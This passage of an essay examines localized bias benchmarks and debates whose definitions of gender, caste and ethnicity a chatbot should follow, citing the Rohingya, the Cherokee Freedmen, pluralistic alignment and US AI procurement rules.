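*Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) adapts only BBQ's gender and sexual-orientation templates for the Philippines, on the grounds that American colonial rule made the Philippines and the United States comparable in these respects. Colonial history is a weak basis for assuming that the categories match. Filipinos use the word *bakla*, which can refer to a feminine gay man or to someone whom Americans would call a transgender woman. An American list puts the first under sexual orientation and the second under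 gender.

Form designers can avoid most of these errors by recording the person's own word and asking separately whether they also want to be included under a broader heading. When translating, a chat model can likewise leave *fa'afafine* in the text and add a short explanation.

### The dominant group's list

Critics of localized taxonomies worry that "local" will mean whatever the most powerful local people think, and the benchmarks give them some evidence. The Korean survey cut the number of templates on sexual orientation from 25 to 12. Jin and colleagues took this as a sign that the Korean public has fewer stereotypes on the subject, but gay Koreans may know of stereotypes that most of the 100 respondents had never noticed. Under the survey's rules, a stereotype that 45 people recognised and 55 did not would be dropped from the test, even though nearly half the country's employers might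 know it.

In Bangladesh, the same three university students decided which new templates to keep, and most of the annotators were aged 20 to 25. *WarBias* (2026), a Ukrainian benchmark of stereotypes about veterans and people displaced by the war, has a category that no American list would have included. But most of its annotators were 18 to 24 and lived in Lviv, and only ten of the 34 said they or someone close to them was a veteran or had been displaced.

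A benchmark's omissions can matter too. For their Indian benchmark, Tomar and colleagues removed BBQ's templates on black and white people and on the stereotype that Jews are greedy, because they considered these irrelevant in India. Such stereotypes are probably less common there, but India has a small Jewish community and many African students. A model that learned antisemitism from American text can also repeat it to an Indian user.

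AlKhamissi and colleagues found similar problems when they examined 20 cultural benchmarks. Many treated a few annotators as representative of a whole culture, and some used the majority's answer as the truth. The researchers chose the benchmarks by hand, so their review shows how these problems arise but not how common they are.

Defenders of local lists can reply that an imported list also reflects a dominant group's view, and that people in the country have even less chance to change it. A Dalit activist can argue with an Indian research team about its categories, but is less likely to influence those on a US form.

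They can also point out that a test should sometimes use the majority's view. A general survey is a good way to find out which stereotypes are widespread, because it asks the people who hold them. But questions about which stereotypes do the most harm, or what a group should be called, need answers from the group itself, and 100 people chosen to represent the whole country will include very few members of a small minority.

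The Spanish team tried to combine the two. Its survey invited anyone to report stereotypes they had heard or experienced, and it contacted associations that represent minorities. A stereotype normally needed three reports to count, but two were enough if at least one came from someone the stereotype had affected. People from majority groups still sent in most of the answers, so the rule corrected only part of the imbalance. A team could go further by surveying each affected group separately and keeping any stereotype that a large share of the group recognises, even if the general public does not.

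AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to record disagreement instead of settling it by a vote. For a category list, this could mean publishing the names that a community rejects and its members' reasons. Recording disagreement makes a test harder to score, because some questions no longer have a single correct answer. An easier safeguard is to keep the templates that a local team drops and run them as a second test. If the Indian team is wrong that antisemitic stereotypes hardly matter in India, the developer finds out before users do, and the extra test takes only a few minutes of computing.

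## Whose definition should a model follow when authorities disagree?

Even a carefully made local list leaves some answers in dispute. Suppose someone in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh asks a chatbot whether Dalit Christians are a Scheduled Caste. Indian law excludes them because of their religion, and many Dalit Christians want that changed. Some Hindu Dalits oppose extending the status because more people would then compete for the places reserved for Scheduled Castes. Scholars have their own views, and the company that built the chatbot has to decide which answer it will give.

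### The person's own word

The philosopher Talia Mae Bettcher argued in *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority* (2009) that trans politics should treat trans people as having authority over their own gender. She thinks that "I am a woman" tells listeners something about the speaker's body in most settings, but that people in some trans communities use the sentence to take on a category, much as someone who says "I am a philosopher" commits herself to living as one. On this view, a listener who answers "No, you aren't" is claiming to understand the speaker's life and reasons better than she does, rather than correcting a factual report.

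Woollard (2026), in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, distinguishes three kinds of authority a speaker might have. Ethical authority means other people have a duty to accept what she says, epistemic authority means her word is the best evidence they have, and metaphysical authority means her claim makes itself true. Woollard argues that Bettcher's account supports all three, though none is absolute. A claim can fail if it is incompatible with how the person lives and makes sense of her life, but outsiders rarely have enough information to judge that, or any right to seek it. A chatbot that has seen only a photograph and a few messages has even less information than most outsiders.

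Woollard discusses an example from the philosopher Gus Turyn in which Dana meets Chris, who is non-binary, and politely says "they" all evening while privately believing that Chris is a man. Turyn thinks Dana wrongs Chris even though her behaviour is faultless. Software can do something similar. In 2014 Facebook began offering its American users dozens of gender options. Users saw their own word on the screen, but the media scholar Rena Bivens found that the database converted custom answers back into something close to the old male and female codes.

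Critics think this gives people too much authority. *The Negotiative Theory of Gender Identity and the Limits of First-Person Authority* (2017) objects that the epistemic version assumes people know themselves more reliably than they do. Woollard's hardest case is the person who killed five people at a queer nightclub in Colorado in 2022, and whose lawyers said days later that their client was non-binary. Woollard thinks others may reasonably reject that claim because the attack targeted the people whose practices give the word its meaning. A model can report what the lawyers said without saying whether it is true.

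Self-identification is a weaker guide to categories that depend on descent or citizenship. In 1986 Elizabeth Warren, later a US senator, described herself as American Indian on her registration card for the Texas bar. In 2018 she published a DNA test that suggested a distant Native American ancestor. The Cherokee Nation objected that such a test has nothing to do with tribal citizenship, which the nation itself grants. Even if Warren sincerely believed her family's stories, she had no authority to decide who is a Cherokee citizen.

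### The community

The Cherokee Nation's objection depends on a claim that Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, make for Indigenous peoples in general. They are political bodies with a right to set their own rules of membership, so "Cherokee" is more like "Canadian" than like "tall". Carroll and colleagues extend this to data about Indigenous people, lands and traditions, most of which other governments and institutions hold. An Indigenous-led workshop in Botswana drafted four principles in 2018:

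- **Collective benefit**: Indigenous peoples should gain from the data and be able to use it themselves.
- **Authority to control**: they decide the rules for the data, including data that others hold.
- **Responsibility**: those who use the data should build respectful relationships with the people it came from and help them develop their own skills.
- **Ethics**: Indigenous peoples judge the harms and benefits by their own values.

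The CARE principles add to an earlier set, FAIR, under which researchers should make data easy to find and reuse. A face dataset with a well-documented "Native American" label could satisfy FAIR even if no Native nation had agreed to the label or the photographs. CARE is not law, but communities have acted on similar ideas. *IKTRACE* (2026) reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents a family of Indigenous languages in North America, demanded that AI repositories delete data improperly taken from it. Deleting data from a repository does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

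Deferring to a community is harder when its members disagree about who belongs. Some Cherokees owned slaves, and an 1866 treaty gave the people they had enslaved, known as Freedmen, the rights of citizens. In 2007 Cherokee voters amended their constitution to exclude descendants of the Freedmen who could not show a Cherokee ancestor "by blood". A US federal court upheld the descendants' rights in 2017, and the Cherokee Supreme Court removed the words "by blood" from the constitution in 2021. A model that followed the 2007 vote would have accepted a majority's decision to exclude the people whose membership was in dispute.

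Dalits have no government or citizenship roll, so it is even less clear whom a company should ask. Madigas and Malas are two large Dalit jatis in Andhra Pradesh and Telangana. Madiga activists campaigned for decades for a separate share of the Scheduled Caste quota, arguing that Malas took most of the places, and Mala organisations opposed them. In 2024 India's Supreme Court ruled that states may divide the quota. A company that consulted "the Dalit community" through one organisation could easily have heard only one side of this dispute.

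Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, want communities to help define fairness, not just label data. They recommend treating conflicts between communities' values as part of a fairness test, not as anomalies. For instance, a test might require full transparency while a community wants to keep some of its knowledge private. They also defend a right to refuse to deal with AI systems, but acknowledge that residents cannot opt out of a predictive tool their local police have adopted. They present no experiment to support the proposal, and it does not settle whom a developer should believe when two groups each claim to represent the same people.

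### The state

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people who disagree about justice still need common rules, and that making laws by a vote in which everyone counts equally respects each of them. Citizens can also challenge a law in court or elect someone to change it. They have no comparable power over a philosopher's theory or a company's instructions to its model.

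The argument from democratic legitimacy fails when a government's definition removes the people it defines from the electorate, as happened to the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people in western Myanmar. A 1982 law gives full citizenship mainly to members of "national races", and the official list of 135 groups leaves the Rohingya out. Officials call them Bengalis, which implies that they are immigrants. In the 2014 census, enumerators refused to record anyone who answered "Rohingya", and the count missed about a million people. A year later the government cancelled the temporary identity cards that had allowed many of them to vote.

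In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. When Pope Francis visited Myanmar that November, he avoided the word "Rohingya" on the advice of local church leaders, who feared reprisals against Christians. He used it a few days later in Bangladesh. A chatbot that followed each country's official list of ethnic groups would routinely make the same switch, and would tell users in Yangon that their Rohingya neighbours were Bengalis.

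Rwanda restricts ethnic labels for a more defensible reason. Belgian colonial officials issued identity cards that stated whether someone was Hutu, Tutsi or Twa, and during the 1994 genocide killers at roadblocks used the cards to pick out Tutsi. The government that took power afterwards removed ethnicity from the cards and encourages people to call themselves simply Rwandan. It also passed laws against "divisionism" and "genocide ideology", which human rights organisations say are vague enough to use against critics. Officials call the Twa, a small and mostly poor minority, "historically marginalised people", which makes it harder to show that they are worse off because they are Twa.

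A state therefore has a good claim to decide what its own forms record, but a much weaker claim to decide which peoples exist. A model could follow Rwanda's policy by declining to guess whether a particular Rwandan is Hutu or Tutsi. But it could not explain the 1994 genocide without naming both groups, and the Rwandan government itself calls it the genocide against the Tutsi.

### Scholars and companies

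Scholars can check the beliefs a definition depends on and notice when it contradicts itself. Woollard thinks philosophers can help workplaces and clubs debating their gender practices, because some people there are sincerely troubled by an apparent incoherence. Bettcher doubts philosophers can contribute much.

Scholarly authority has a bad record on caste. Herbert Risley, the British ethnographer who ran India's 1901 census, tried to rank castes by social standing and argued that a caste's status corresponded to the shape of its members' noses. Modern scholars would reject his measurements, but they still disagree about what would make "This person is Black" true. Their work is a good reason to drop a false belief, but it is seldom enough to choose a definition for everyone.

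If nobody else decides, the company does by default. Its best argument for deciding openly is that a published rule is better than whatever the training text happens to contain, because users can read and criticise it. A company with customers in many countries may also be able to refuse a government that wants to erase a minority. But users did not elect the company, and it has its own interests, such as serving advertisers, who had more use for two gender codes than for dozens.

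### Three ways to represent disagreement

A company could try to avoid choosing one authority. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to represent people who disagree. The table applies each to Grace's question.

| Form of pluralism | What the model does | Are Dalit Christians a Scheduled Caste? |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | gives every reasonable answer | explains the law, then the arguments for and against changing it |
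| Steerable | answers from a perspective that someone has chosen | makes the case as a Dalit Christian campaigner would |
| Distributional | gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | answers "yes" in 31% of its replies if 31% of that population would |

The Overton form takes its name from a term in political science for the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. If R is the set of question-and-answer pairs that count as reasonable, the model should give every answer in

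W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}

for the question x. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones, which someone can verify conclusively or which nearly everyone accepts. That helps with Grace's question, because the current law has a correct answer and only the question of what it should be has several reasonable ones. A model that presented her eligibility as a matter of opinion could lead her to waste an application.

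Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a "reasonable" answer is less helpful in Myanmar. An answer can qualify because "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it, and many people there believe that the Rohingya are foreigners. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to exclude answers for reasons such as safety, and warn that a badly chosen range of reasonable answers creates false balance. But a developer who excludes the claim that the Rohingya are foreigners has already decided whose judgement counts.

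Steering works well when Grace wants help with a speech, but not when someone sets the perspective without telling her, or when the model invents a single "Dalit view" and ignores the dispute between Madigas and Malas. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad attributes can lead to stereotyping. Someone also has to decide which perspectives to allow, since a user could ask for the view of people who think untouchability is right.

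Matching a model's answers to the spread of opinion in a population is useful for simulating a survey, but a person who asks for advice needs the same answer every time. The results also depend heavily on which population is chosen. Suppose 1,000 Indians, 20 of them Dalit Christians, are asked whether Dalit Christians should have Scheduled Caste status. If 18 of the 20 and 294 of the other 980 say yes, a model matched to the whole group will produce a yes 31% of the time, and one matched to Dalit Christians will produce a yes 90% of the time. If all 18 changed their answer to no, the 31% would fall by less than two percentage points.

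*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, therefore asks developers to state whether success is defined by the judgements of everyone, a country or region, or a smaller group. It also identifies a gap in research on models that present the range of reasonable views within one group. For Dalits, that range would include the disagreement between Hindus and Christians over Scheduled Caste status. These distinctions clarify what a developer has chosen, but they do not show which choice is right.

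### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, is closest to the Overton form. Its 2025 editions told models to describe the significant views fairly when people disagreed. On moral questions, models were to give the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but to answer plainly when the question was easy, such as whether slavery was wrong.

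In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to give balanced information, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Companies that build products on Claude can change some of its defaults, but they may not use it to discriminate illegally against their users.

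Neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's document defines "woman", lists castes, or tells a model to adopt the definitions in local law. The Model Spec treats law mostly as a limit on what a model may do. Anthropic's document lists the rule of law as one consideration among several, alongside fairness and the safety of vulnerable groups. Both leave much to the model's judgement, which is sensible for documents that cover millions of conversations but makes particular answers hard to predict.

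Neutral terms are not always available. In Myanmar, using either "Rohingya" or "Bengali" takes a side. A model that used "Muslims in Rakhine State" to avoid controversy would be less accurate, because the phrase also covers the Kaman, a Muslim people whom the government does recognise. It would also leave out the name the Rohingya use.

### What the US government will buy

The US federal government is trying to influence these choices as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars models from manipulating answers in favour of dogmas "such as DEI" (diversity, equity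 and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's description of DEI in AI includes "transgenderism", unconscious bias, systemic racism and the manipulation of race or sex in a model's output. It does not define "woman", though a separate order from January 2025 defines sex for the government's own purposes. A supplier could reasonably fear breaking the neutrality rule if its model's output includes an unprompted statement that trans women are women. Read literally, the rule would also cover an unprompted statement of the opposite, but the order's examples make it doubtful that officials would worry equally about both.

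Under the order, suppliers can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) implements this by requiring agencies to ask every supplier of a language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guidance, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for bias test results, or about changes made to comply with another government's regulations. A company that adjusted its model for European law might therefore have to explain this to a US agency. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

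Technology companies criticised the "unbiased AI principles" in a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA mostly dropped the phrase, along with the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. GSA has not yet put the clause through formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

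The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that a 20 October memo calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and gives buyers contract language they can adapt. A company that sells to both could therefore face different wording in each contract.

These rules cover only what the government buys, and the order says the federal government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately. The rules may still affect everyone else, because companies save money by selling much the same model to all their customers. The risk is greatest if "unsolicited ideological content" comes to mean any mention of a definition that current officials reject. A nurse at a government hospital who asks how to address a trans patient needs an answer, regardless of the purchasing officer's views on gender.

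### Dividing authority by task

A company can have its model follow different authorities for different questions, even when the same user, such as Grace, asks them all. The model can use the law's definition for legal advice, a person's own definition when addressing or describing them, and other people's perceptions when studying discrimination.

| Task | Whose definition | What the model tells Grace |
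|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | the law's | She cannot claim a Scheduled Caste place, but Andhra Pradesh has a separate backward-class group for Christians from those castes. |
| Writing her biography | her own | It calls her a Dalit Christian if that is the term she uses. |
| Investigating a landlord | the landlord's | It asks for evidence that he took her for a Dalit. |

The three answers do not contradict one another as long as the model makes clear whose definition it is using. The same division works for a trans woman in Britain. When advising on the Equality Act, the model has to explain that "woman" there refers to biological sex, but it can still call her "she". The legal answer can also depend on perception, because the Act covers discrimination based on a mistaken belief about someone's sex. The UK Supreme Court pointed out in its 2025 ruling that she may therefore be able to claim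 sex discrimination if an employer pays her less because he thinks she was born female.

Turyn might object that a model is playing along if it uses her pronouns without a position on what she is. If she asks whether she is "really" a woman, a developer who accepts Woollard's argument would want the model to say yes, and one who thinks the word means "adult female" would want it to say no. The task rule does not settle this. A model can explain what each definition implies and why people hold it, without treating the legal answer as final. That is more informative than a refusal, though some users will still find it evasive.

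The division also fails when one answer has to serve two tasks. For years, England's health service used a patient's registered gender to decide whom to invite for cervical screening. A trans man who registered as male got letters with the right title but no automatic invitation, even if he still had a cervix. Separate fields for title and screening would fix this, but anyone who saw both could tell that he was trans, so the health service would also have to restrict who can see the screening field.

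People may also disagree about which task they are performing. Members of a swimming club deciding whether a trans woman may join a women's race could treat this as a question of law, respect or physical advantage, and each leads to a different definition of "woman". Their disagreement is largely about which of these matters most. A model that silently picked one would settle the dispute while appearing only to apply a rule.

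The hardest cases are those in which the law itself is unjust. In 2025 the Andhra Pradesh High Court dismissed a pastor's case under a law that punishes caste abuse of people from Scheduled Castes. He said a group of men had assaulted him and insulted his caste, but the court held that he had lost his Scheduled Caste status by becoming a Christian. If Grace's landlord attacked her, a model would have to warn her about this ruling, but it should not conclude from it that caste had nothing to do with the attack. The model could help her look for other laws to use, or help her write to her member of parliament about changing this law.

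Merely using the legal term can harm the Rohingya. In a 2014 pilot scheme in Rakhine State, people who applied for citizenship had to accept the label "Bengali". An AI agent filling in such a form could not enter both "Rohingya" and "Bengali", and entering the legally required term would concede on the applicant's behalf that he was a foreigner. The agent should stop, explain what accepting the label would concede and what might happen if he refuses, and let him choose. If an official uploaded a list of villagers and asked which were "Bengalis" under the 1982 law, the term's official status would be no reason for a model to help.
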